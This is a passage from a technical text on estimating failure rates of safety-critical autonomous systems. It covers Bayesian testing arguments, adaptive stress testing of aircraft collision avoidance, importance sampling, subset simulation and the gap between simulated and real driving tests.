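Developers usually have some evidence about a system before the final test, for instance from simulations or from verifying a simple emergency-stop program that overrides the neural network. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and when failures are very rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's exact shape.

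Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to self-driving cars. In this version, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and names a lowest credible failure rate, since even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

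Suppose the car has driven n miles without a death, and the assessor wants to claim that its death rate per mile is at most p. In the least favourable prior, the good cars are only as good as the goal, with a rate of exactly ε, and the bad ones are just above p, where the test has the most difficulty exposing them. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

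To reach a probability C, the car needs about

n = ln(C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)) / (p − ε) miles.

The table below applies this to the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, with a goal of one hundredth of that rate and C = 95%.

| Confidence before driving that the car meets the goal (θ) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
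| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The classical calculation, which uses no prior evidence, gave 275 million miles. Someone who is 90% confident beforehand therefore saves about three quarters of the driving, while a sceptic needs more than the classical figure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level. However, the classical 95% means that a bad car would pass the test at most 5% of the time, whereas this 95% is the probability that the car is good enough, given the prior belief.

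The last row shows the danger, because someone who is already 95% confident doesn't need to drive at all. The case for the car then depends entirely on how that person justifies the 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of earlier systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults. This could work for an emergency-stop program with a clear specification. It works less well for the network itself, because failures of neural networks are too easy to find for anyone to suppose that a network is perfect, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023).

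The saving also depends on the record containing no deaths. Zhao and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile as an example of a lowest credible rate. If the record contains one death, the least favourable prior assigns the good cars that rate. A death would then be almost inconceivable for a good car, so it counts heavily against the car being tested. For θ = 90%, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation. The requirement would therefore change more than twentyfold depending on whether the oracle counts a death like that of the motorcyclist who ran into a Waymo car.

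In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned movement. It can fail by blocking a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one. They show that if the log records that failures occurred but not which kind, even attempts to use it conservatively can give dangerously optimistic results.

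### What the guarantee depends on

All these methods produce the same form of guarantee, which Bensalem and colleagues write as

Pr_D(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

In words, the failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if situations occur as often as in the distribution D. In Zhao's example, a company accepts one version of a customer-service chatbot for billing disputes if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure in a conversation is below 2.5%. The acceptance applies only for a stated period and to customers whose requests follow the stated operating distribution.

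Errors in the distribution matter little when the system performs about equally well in every class. If half the photographs showed dogs, instead of three in seven, the classifier's accuracy would fall only from 90.7% to 90%. Such errors matter much more when failures are concentrated in a rare class. A car that fails only in fog would fail twice as often if there were twice as much fog. Zhao reports that the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. A user who gives it nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would see 87% accuracy, while a user with the opposite mix would see 59%.

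Testers can carry this uncertainty into the result. Tunctürk and colleagues use a log of past use to estimate the share of a class as a range. If m of M recorded situations belong to the class, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets the weight given to prior ignorance. With s = 2, one foggy trip in 100 gives a range of 1.0% to 2.9%. A hundred foggy trips in 10,000 narrow it to between 1.00% and 1.02%, although this range does not include ordinary sampling error. When they let the share of simple cases in their chemical example vary from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%, the range of possible failure rates for a majority vote of the three models widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

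Dividing the model into classes helps when conditions change. If a railway moves its trains to a snowier region, the tester can give the snow classes more weight and recalculate the failure rate without running new tests, provided the rate within each class stays the same. This doesn't work for situations missing from the model, such as a new type of vehicle on the crossings. It may also fail after a software update, which can change the rate in every class. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to new versions and environments, but the assessor then has to justify a prior belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.

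Averages can also hide failures that affect one group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that misses people on the track with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if they have light skin and 2 × 10⁻⁸ if they have dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸, which would meet a requirement of 10⁻⁸ even though the detector is two hundred times more likely to miss a person with dark skin. He proposes setting the limit for each group separately and drawing test cases from the operating distribution within that group. Each group then needs its own full set of tests.

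Rare but severe situations need the same remedy. Suppose a person is on the track in one situation out of 10,000. A representative set of 3,130 cases has a 73% chance of containing no such situation, and if one does appear, the pass mark still allows 22 failures. A detector that misses every person on the track could therefore pass easily. The tester can set a separate limit for situations with a person on the track and run thousands of them, varying the weather, track and lighting as they vary in practice. This works only for dangers the tester can name in advance.

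## Searching for failures and estimating how rare they are

A tester can use a program to search for dangers that nobody has identified in advance. The program varies the random elements of the simulation, such as gusts of wind and the movements of other road users, until some combination makes the system fail. Engineers call these elements disturbances, and a test case is a sequence of them, one for each time step.

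*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. In the table, x is a sequence of disturbances and p(x) is its probability in real use, which the tester takes from a model of the operating distribution.

| Task | Question | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Can the system fail? | Find any x that makes it violate the property |
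| Most-likely-failure analysis | Which failure is most likely? | Among all x that cause a failure, find the one with the largest p(x) |
| Failure probability estimation | How often will it fail? | Find μ, the total probability of all x that cause a failure |

For a car in traffic, falsification alone is often too easy. An oncoming driver can always swerve across the centre line at the last moment, causing a crash that no software could avoid. The developer learns nothing about the car when the search finds such a crash. The other two tasks take into account how probable the swerve is.

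### Turning a requirement into a number

An oracle that only returns pass or fail can't guide a search toward failures, because a run that narrowly avoided a collision gets the same result as one that never came close. Testers therefore write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and calculate a number called robustness for each run. Robustness is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much.

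| Part of the requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A quantity x is at least c | x − c |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| Always A | The smallest value of A during the run |
| Eventually A | The largest value of A during the run |

For example, two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The requirement is that at every moment the horizontal distance h is at least 500 feet or the vertical distance v is at least 100 feet. Its robustness is

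ρ = min over t of max(h(t) − 500, v(t) − 100).

Suppose the aircraft are closest when h is 400 and v is 160. The horizontal term is −100 and the vertical term is 60, so the robustness at that moment is 60. If the robustness is higher at every other moment, the run passes with 60 feet to spare. If the vertical distance had been 80 feet, the robustness would have been −20 and the run would have failed.

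Falsification is now a minimisation problem. In simulated annealing, one of the standard methods, the program changes the disturbances slightly and runs the simulator again. It keeps the change if robustness falls, and sometimes if robustness rises, so it doesn't get stuck at a near miss that no small change can turn into a failure. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one, which helps when each simulation is slow. Two free toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, are now the usual benchmarks for these methods.

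The choice of number matters a lot. In the aircraft example, one foot of height counts the same as one foot of horizontal distance, but horizontal distances are usually much larger, so they can dominate the result. Rescaling them both helps, but the tester may not know their ranges beforehand.

Long encounters also have too many possible sequences of disturbances to test them all. With ten possible disturbances each second, a 50-second encounter has 10⁵⁰ sequences. Tree-based methods reduce the work by returning to a promising moment in an earlier run and trying different continuations from there.

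### Finding likely failures in aircraft collision avoidance

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely failure with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Here the program chooses the disturbances. Its reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it doesn't;
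- at each step before the end, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the last part of the reward favours likely sequences. Suppose one collision requires two manoeuvres that each have a probability of 1 in 100, and another requires a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The logarithms add up to −9.2 for the first collision and −6.9 for the second, so the second receives a higher reward. The gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be large enough for an unlikely crash to receive a higher reward than a likely near miss.

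Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied the prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state the researchers could not see. They therefore had their algorithm choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it.

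It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seeds tried so far. At each branching point it either adds a new seed or takes the existing one with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward that followed from the seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The square root favours seeds with few trials.

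The researchers searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, they found 25. They ran random simulations of two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time and found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched each one for a failure.

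Many of the failures involved timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond, so the pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search also found cases where all three received conflicting messages from one another and flew on at the same climb rate. This is a real design fault, because the aircraft coordinate in pairs and pairwise agreements can conflict when there are three aircraft. The developers already knew about it and were working on it.

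Other findings depend more on the simulator's assumptions, because "most likely" always means most likely according to the model. In some runs, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator didn't include.

The most likely sequence may also not be an example of the most likely kind of failure. Suppose one kind of collision can happen in only one way, with probability 10⁻⁸, while another can happen in 10,000 slightly different ways, each with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The search would return the first kind, although the second is a hundred times more likely overall. The values that Lee and colleagues report, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one encounter, are probability densities, so they can be used to compare similar runs but are not the chances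 of a collision.

A variant called differential adaptive stress testing runs two systems side by side and searches for cases where only one fails. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 28 failures of ACAS X that the older system, TCAS, avoided, from 10 starting positions. With the roles reversed, it found 39 failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting positions. If the two systems were equally likely to yield such starting positions, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time, so this is only modest evidence that ACAS X is safer. Ordinary random simulation gave much stronger evidence. On one set of about six million encounters, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was 20% lower with ACAS X. The search was more useful for showing developers how the remaining failures happen.

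### When the search finds nothing

A failure found by any of these methods proves that the simulated system can fail, but someone still has to check whether the real system would fail too. A search that finds no failure is very little evidence that none exists. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters without a reported failure, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no failure was possible or the algorithm had missed one. Their tree search approaches the best answer as the number of runs goes to infinity, but that does not establish how close it is after 2,000 runs.

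The tester cannot apply the 3/n bound to a search that finds no failures, because the search chooses each run based on earlier ones instead of drawing it independently from the operating distribution. If robustness falls steadily as runs approach most failures but not as they approach one particular failure, the search may spend all its runs elsewhere and miss that failure. A tester can plant known faults in the system and count how many the search finds, which at least shows how well it finds faults of that kind.

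A search that finds no failures can prove safety if the tester knows how quickly robustness can change. Suppose that changing the starting gap between two cars by 1 metre changes their closest distance during the run by at most 2 metres. If the tester tries starting gaps 5 metres apart, every gap in the range is within 2.5 metres of a tested one, so its closest distance is within 5 metres of a tested result. If the cars stay more than 5 metres apart in every test, they can't collide from any starting gap in the range.

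Driving software rarely has such a limit, because a small change can change its decision. Apollo waited safely when an approaching car was 85 metres away, but a distance of 90 metres led to a collision. The number of test cases also grows exponentially with the number of disturbances, so this approach only suits small problems.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure probability, the tester needs failures and also needs to know how much each should count. Let F(x) be 1 if the disturbances x cause a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

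μ = ∫ p(x) F(x) dx.

Importance sampling draws the test cases from a different distribution q, called the proposal, which produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the integral unchanged:

μ = ∫ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x) dx.

The tester can therefore run N test cases drawn from q, give each failure the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), add up the weights, and divide by N. This is the same correction as reweighting foggy and clear trips, applied to whole sequences of disturbances. If the proposal makes a failure 1,000 times more common than it is in real use, that failure counts as one thousandth of a failure.

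Suppose the true failure probability μ is 10⁻⁶. With N runs of plain sampling, the relative standard error is √((1 − μ)/(Nμ)), which is close to 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. Reaching an error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or 10⁸ runs. Now suppose a proposal makes one run in ten fail and every failure has the same weight, which must then be 10⁻⁵. The relative error becomes √(0.9/(0.1N)), which reaches 10% at N = 900. The tester would see about 90 failures, giving an estimate of 90 × 10⁻⁵/900 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability.

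This saving depends on the proposal reaching every kind of failure. Suppose the system also fails in a second region of disturbances, with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶, and the proposal never samples that region. The estimate after 900 runs is still about 10⁻⁶, with a 95% interval from 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but the true failure probability is now 5 × 10⁻⁶. After 90,000 runs, the interval narrows to 2% either side of the estimate, which is still too low by a factor of five. Plain sampling would avoid this error, since about four fifths of its failures would come from the second region.

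The usual warning signs don't help here. Corso and colleagues suggest looking for very large weights, which show that the proposal draws some important cases too rarely, but in this example all the failures have equal weights, so the estimate looks excellent. The weights of all runs, including the safe ones, should average 1 if the proposal covers everything that can happen, but here the difference from 1 is only four in a million, which is far too small to notice.

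A common precaution is to draw some runs from the real operating distribution, p. Say the tester draws 900 runs from the proposal and another 900 from p. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, but it can still be wrong nearly every time. The 900 runs from p have only a 0.36% chance of including a failure from the second region, so the tester will almost always report 10⁻⁶ as before. If such a failure does appear, it has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about one in 900.

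Even a proposal that reaches every failure can be inefficient. The ideal proposal produces nothing but failures, in the same proportions as real use:

q*(x) = p(x)F(x)/μ.

Every weight then equals μ, so a single run gives μ exactly. Nobody can construct this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown μ, but it is the target to approximate. For any other proposal, the squared relative error is (M − 1)/N, where M is the average of q*(x)/q(x) over all failures. In the 900-run example, M is 10.

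Small mismatches multiply over a long scenario. If each of 50 independent steps contributes a factor of 1.2 to M, then M is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and getting the error down to 10% takes 910,000 runs instead of 900. So a method that works well for a few fixed settings may do badly on a minute of traffic.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, avoids the need to write down a proposal. It divides a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If c(x) is a measure of safety such as robustness, the tester sets a series of falling thresholds, ending with the one that defines a failure. The failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

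μ = P(c < c₁) · P(c < c₂ given c < c₁) · … · P(c < c_K given c < c_(K−1)).

Each factor can be quite large even if μ is tiny. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, six factors of 0.1 are enough.

A tester might start with 1,000 runs from the operating distribution and keep the 100 in which the cars came closest to each other. Suppose the cars came within 8 metres in all 100 runs, so 8 metres becomes the first threshold. The program copies these runs until it has 1,000 again and makes random changes to each copy. It rejects any change that stops the cars from coming within 8 metres, and it accepts or rejects the others so that likely disturbances remain more common than unlikely ones. After enough changes, the 1,000 runs represent what happens in real use when the cars come within 8 metres. The program then keeps the closest 100 of these, which sets a lower threshold, and repeats the process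 until the cars collide.

If the runs at each level were independent, each factor would have a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1N), and these squared errors would add across the six factors. An overall relative error of 10% would then take N = 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, compared with 10⁸ for plain sampling. The actual reduction is smaller than this factor of 3,000 because copies resemble their originals and the program needs extra runs to make them differ.

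Corso and colleagues note that this method works better than methods that fit an explicit distribution when there are many disturbances, and that researchers have used it on driving policies with many parameters. But it can miss a second kind of failure. Suppose a car may collide with a vehicle cutting in or with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The cut-ins produce many close calls, while the pedestrian is far from the car until the last moment. The 100 runs that come closest to a collision will probably all be cut-ins, and small changes to a cut-in are unlikely to produce a hidden pedestrian.

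### Replacing the simulator with a cheaper model

Some systems' test results show only whether they failed, not how close they came to failing. For example, a neural network that looks for a runway in camera images either finds it or doesn't. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) handles this case with a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts whether the system will fail on an input the tester hasn't tried. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which bases each prediction on nearby test results and also gives its uncertainty.

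In every round, the algorithm chooses three new test cases:

- one where the surrogate is most uncertain;
- one near the predicted boundary between passes and failures;
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, with common conditions more likely than rare ones.

The first two choices also favour common conditions, but less so with each round. The algorithm then runs the real system on the three cases and refits the surrogate.

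At the end, it estimates the failure probability from the surrogate alone. For a problem with two inputs, it evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points, adds up the operating probabilities of the points where the surrogate predicts a failure, and divides by the total for all points. The 250,000 evaluations take little compute because none requires running the simulator.

The main application is a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator produces an image from two numbers, the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A test counts as a failure if the network misses the runway. Moss and colleagues write that the aircraft's developer was using the method to supplement its certification work with the FAA.

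They report a more accurate estimate with orders of magnitude fewer runs than existing methods. They compared the methods on artificial problems with known answers and gave each sampling method 252,500 runs. On the problem most like the runway detector, plain sampling produced no estimate. The reduction in runs is plausible when failures form a few large, solid regions of a two-dimensional input space, as they do in these problems.

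The surrogate could easily miss a narrow failure region. If 999 test cases were spread evenly over a square, they would be about 3% of its width apart, and a failure region as narrow, relative to the range tested, as the one in which Apollo collided could fit between them. The importance sampling that Moss and colleagues describe as unbiased is, in this case, unbiased for the surrogate's failure probability, which may differ from the detector's. The method also becomes harder to use as inputs are added. A grid of 500 values for each of five inputs has about 3 × 10¹³ points, and the time to fit the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests.

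### Teaching the traffic to cause failures

For longer scenarios, researchers build the proposal one step at a time. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, prove that the ideal proposal has a simple form if the current state contains everything relevant to the future and the disturbances are the only source of chance. Let v(s) be the probability of a failure starting from state s, and let s′ be the state that follows disturbance x. The proposal should choose x with probability

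π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(s′)/v(s).

Suppose another driver has a 1% chance of speeding up. The probability of a collision is 10% if the driver speeds up and 0.01% otherwise. The total probability of a collision from this state is then v(s) = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. Under the proposal, the driver speeds up 91% of the time, because 91% of the collisions from this state begin that way.

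Calculating v for every state is difficult. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer worked backwards from collisions, using 900 possible states for each vehicle. Two vehicles have 810,000 joint states, which is manageable, but five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. They therefore solved each pairing of the tested car with one other vehicle and trained a neural network to combine the answers. Their approach found more failures than the methods they compared it with, although the tested car followed simple driving rules and wasn't a full autopilot.

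Feng and colleagues applied a similar idea to a real car in a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated vehicles to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Few moments in ordinary traffic affect safety, so a learning program would get little useful information from each mile. They therefore removed the uneventful states from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is what "dense" refers to. They then drove an automated car on physical test tracks while a simulator surrounded it with virtual traffic.

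They reported that this sped up the evaluation by a factor of 10³ to 10⁵. Altering only a few moments matters for the statistics as well as the training, because the weights change only at those moments. In the earlier example, altering 50 steps multiplied M by 9,100, whereas altering three would multiply it by 1.7.

A speed-up of 10⁵ would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 2,750, but the shorter test would not support the same claim on its own. Unlike driving 275 million ordinary miles, it assumes that the model of how often human drivers make each dangerous manoeuvre is accurate, and that the trained traffic produces every important kind of crash.

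*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains a neural network to choose disturbances based on the current state, without first calculating v(s). The program keeps a collection of runs and gradually replaces them with runs that are closer to failure or more likely. After each round, it adjusts the network so that it is more likely to produce the runs in the collection.

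In one test, Delecki and colleagues used a controller that balances an upright pendulum. The network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, which produced falls to both sides, while 200 plain random runs produced none. The researchers report that their method gave more accurate estimates on four systems than the methods they compared it with. Their training method strongly penalises a network that gives a known failure too little probability. This helps to keep both kinds of fall in the proposal, but it can't do the same for a failure that no run has come near.

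Diffusion models, best known from image generators, can also generate varied failures. They learn to turn random noise into realistic examples through many small corrections. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) trains one on simulated runs, repeatedly steering it towards runs closer to failure. Unlike a simple bell-shaped proposal, a diffusion model can represent several very different kinds of failure at once. But importance sampling also requires the exact probability q(x) with which the model generates each run. Calculating this for a diffusion model takes a lot of computation, so these models are easier to use for finding failures than for estimating how rare they are.

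The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers many of these techniques. A free PDF was already available when a speaker at JuliaCon (2025), a programming conference, demonstrated the book's algorithms on aircraft collision avoidance. All four of its authors helped develop methods described here. Kochenderfer co-wrote the papers on adaptive stress testing, Bayesian safety validation and both step-by-step proposals, so much of the evidence for these methods comes from one research group and its collaborators.

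### Guarantees from a limited number of runs

A developer has to decide whether to release a system after a finite number of tests, so a method that gives the right answer only as the number of tests approaches infinity cannot fully justify that decision.

| Method | After a limited number of runs | As the number of runs goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs at real-world frequency | Exact bounds, such as 3/n after no failures | Reaches the true failure probability |
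| Even grid, with a known limit on how fast robustness changes | Can prove that no failure exists in the tested range | Same |
| Falsification and adaptive stress testing | Any failure found is conclusive for the simulator; an empty search gives no bound | Some algorithms reach the worst or most likely failure, others have no such proof |
| Importance sampling | A bound only if the tester knows the largest weight any failure could have | Reaches the true failure probability if the proposal can produce every failure |
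| Subset simulation | No general bound | Reaches the true failure probability if the random changes can lead to every failure |
| Bayesian safety validation | No bound on failures between tested points | Explores the whole input space |

A valid bound can still be too loose to be useful. Corso and colleagues give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality for a test of N runs without failures. If the true failure probability is at least p₀, the chance of seeing no failures is at most 2e^(−2Np₀²). By this formula, showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs would take about 1.8 million runs. The exact calculation behind the 3/n rule requires only about 3,000.

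The same inequality gives a good result for importance sampling when the weights are small. If no failure can have a weight above 10⁻⁵, about 4,600 runs are enough to estimate μ to within 2 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. But this limit must also hold for failures the tester has never seen. The second failure region in the earlier example violates it because the proposal gives that region zero probability, and the tester could not detect this from the 4,600 results.

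To account for failures that the search missed, a tester can combine importance sampling, which estimates the probability of the failures found, with a separate set of random runs at real-world frequency. If n such runs contain no new kind of failure, the total probability of all the missed kinds is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to 10⁻⁶ takes three million runs, in which the second region would have caused about 12 failures. That is far more than 900 runs, but only 3% of the 10⁸ that plain sampling would need for a 10% error. For a bound of 10⁻⁹, the random runs alone would number three billion.

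## When results from a simulator hold in the real world

Sifakis objects to the claim that a driving system is safe enough because it has driven ten billion miles in simulation, since the claim leaves out how a simulated mile relates to a real one. If the miles were real and no one died, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on the death rate of 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 1/36 of the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. For simulated miles, the same calculation bounds only the rate of deaths in the simulation.

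A developer must justify two assumptions before applying the figure to real roads. The first, which Sifakis stresses, is that the simulated miles contain each kind of road, traffic and weather in proportion to its importance in real driving. The second is that the simulated car does what the real car would have done in the same situation. Reweighting can correct the mix if the real proportions are known, but checking whether the simulated car behaves like the real one requires real runs.

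### Where simulators go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. It divides a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated.

| Part of the test | What it includes | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road and weather | The simulated road has no wet patches |
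| Actors | Other road users | Simulated pedestrians never change their minds |
| Perception | What the sensors deliver | Simulated lidar ignores spray from other cars |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position | The simulator supplies an exact position, while a real receiver drifts |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics | Simulated brakes reach full force at once |
| Control | The driving software and its computer | The test computer is faster than the one in the car |

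An error in any of these parts can cause a false alarm, where the system fails only in simulation, which wastes engineers' time. It can also cause false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, which leaves a dangerous fault in the car.

The size of a simulator's error doesn't reliably predict whether it will change a test's result. Apollo collided when an approaching car was 90 metres away but not at 85 or 95, so a simulator that placed the car five metres too near or too far would have missed the collision. At 200 metres, the same error would probably not have changed the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues make a similar point about realism. More lifelike images may not change how the car drives, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car is close to braking too late.

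Some tests leave out a component, as the 2024 tests of modular autopilots did with perception, so errors in simulating it can't distort the results. But the results also provide no evidence about that component.

### The validity domain of a model

No simulation model is accurate everywhere, so a tester needs to know where it is accurate enough. In *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups for Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Braun, Steimle and colleagues define a model's validity domain as the set of operating conditions under which it is sufficiently valid. They write it as a contract with an assumption A about the conditions and a guarantee G about the accuracy.

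Each test case gets a contract too, which states the conditions it will involve and the accuracy it needs. A model is suitable for the test case if

A(model) ⊇ A(test) and G(model) ⊆ G(test).

A simulator's model must be valid in all the conditions the test involves and at least as accurate as the test requires. Suppose a model of a car's brakes predicts stopping distance to within 1 metre on dry roads at up to 100 km/h. A tester could use it for a dry-road test at 80 km/h that needs accuracy to within 2 metres. For the same test on a wet road, the tester would need another model or a real car.

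A complete simulation combines many models, so Braun and colleagues propose that software should combine the models' contracts and compare the combined contract with the test case. They also derive monitors that check each run. If the simulated car unexpectedly reached 110 km/h, a monitor could flag the result as outside the brake model's domain.

This bookkeeping is useful because no expert could do it by hand for thousands of test cases. But somebody still has to measure real stopping distances to establish the 1-metre figure. Such a contract is also much easier to write for brakes than for a simulated camera. Engineers know that speed and wetness affect braking, but nobody has a full list of the image details that affect a neural network.

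### Why a small overall gap is not small enough

A single measurement of the difference between simulation and reality, added to every result as a margin of error, gives a useless answer for rare failures.

Let P be the real distribution of scenarios and Q the simulated one, where a scenario includes the car's own behaviour. A standard measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event:

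TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

A failure is one such event, so

P(failure) ≤ Q(failure) + TV(P, Q).

Suppose the distance is at most 0.01, which would make the simulator excellent, and the simulated failure rate is 10⁻⁶. The tester has then shown only that the real failure rate is at most 0.010001, or about one run in 100. Estimating the simulated rate more precisely, for example by importance sampling, would not help.

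No better bound is possible without further information. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 1% of real runs, and the simulator reproduces the other 99% perfectly but never includes this case. The total variation distance is then 0.01. If the car hits the pedestrian every time, it fails in about 1% of real runs, which is almost exactly the bound.

To support a real failure rate near 10⁻⁶ in this way, the tester would have to show that the distance is also about 10⁻⁶. This means ruling out any kind of situation that occurs once in a million real runs but is missing from the simulator. Doing so takes about three million real runs, as many as testing the real car directly.

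A bound on the ratio of real to simulated probabilities would be much more useful. If no scenario were more than twice as likely in reality as in simulation, a simulated failure rate of 10⁻⁶ would imply a real rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁶. However, the bound has to hold even for the rarest scenarios, for which the tester has the least real data.

### The same tests in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same test cases in a simulator and on a test track. They described the situation in Scenic, a programming language for scenarios. A Scenic program fixes some features of a scene and gives a probability distribution for the rest. In their program, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway, and walks on. The pedestrian sets off after 7 to 15 seconds, walks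 4 to 7 metres, and hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds, with every value in each range equally likely.

The researchers drew 1,294 test cases from this program and ran them in the LGSVL simulator on a detailed digital copy of the GoMentum Station track in California. About 2% of the cases failed, meaning that the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

The researchers then picked seven cases to run on a test track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but lay close to failures, and two had passed comfortably. A real Lincoln running the Apollo 3.5 driving software made 23 runs in total across these cases. A dummy on a moving platform stood in for the pedestrian.

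| Result in simulation | Safe track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (5 cases) | 14 | 1 |
| Fail (2 cases) | 3 | 5 |

Simulated failures therefore carried over to the track in 62.5% of runs, and simulated passes in 93.3%. Both figures are rough because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals would be 24% to 91% for failures and 68% to nearly 100% for passes. The actual uncertainty is larger because the runs repeated only seven cases.

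Simulation succeeded at finding faults. It identified a case in which the car hit the dummy on the first run. Trying all 1,294 cases on the track would have been impractical, because eight people needed half a day to set it up and another half to complete about 25 runs.

The results are less encouraging for estimating a failure rate. If the two percentages applied to all 1,294 cases, 1.25% of cases would fail both in simulation and in reality (62.5% of 2%), and another 6.5% would pass in simulation but fail in reality (6.7% of 98%). The real failure rate would then be nearly four times the simulated one, and more than four fifths of real failures would be in cases that had passed in simulation. This estimate is too pessimistic, because ten of the 15 runs of passing cases were of the three cases chosen for lying close to failures, and all five runs of the comfortable cases were safe. Still,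 it shows why 93% agreement on passes is poor evidence of the real failure rate when failures are rare.

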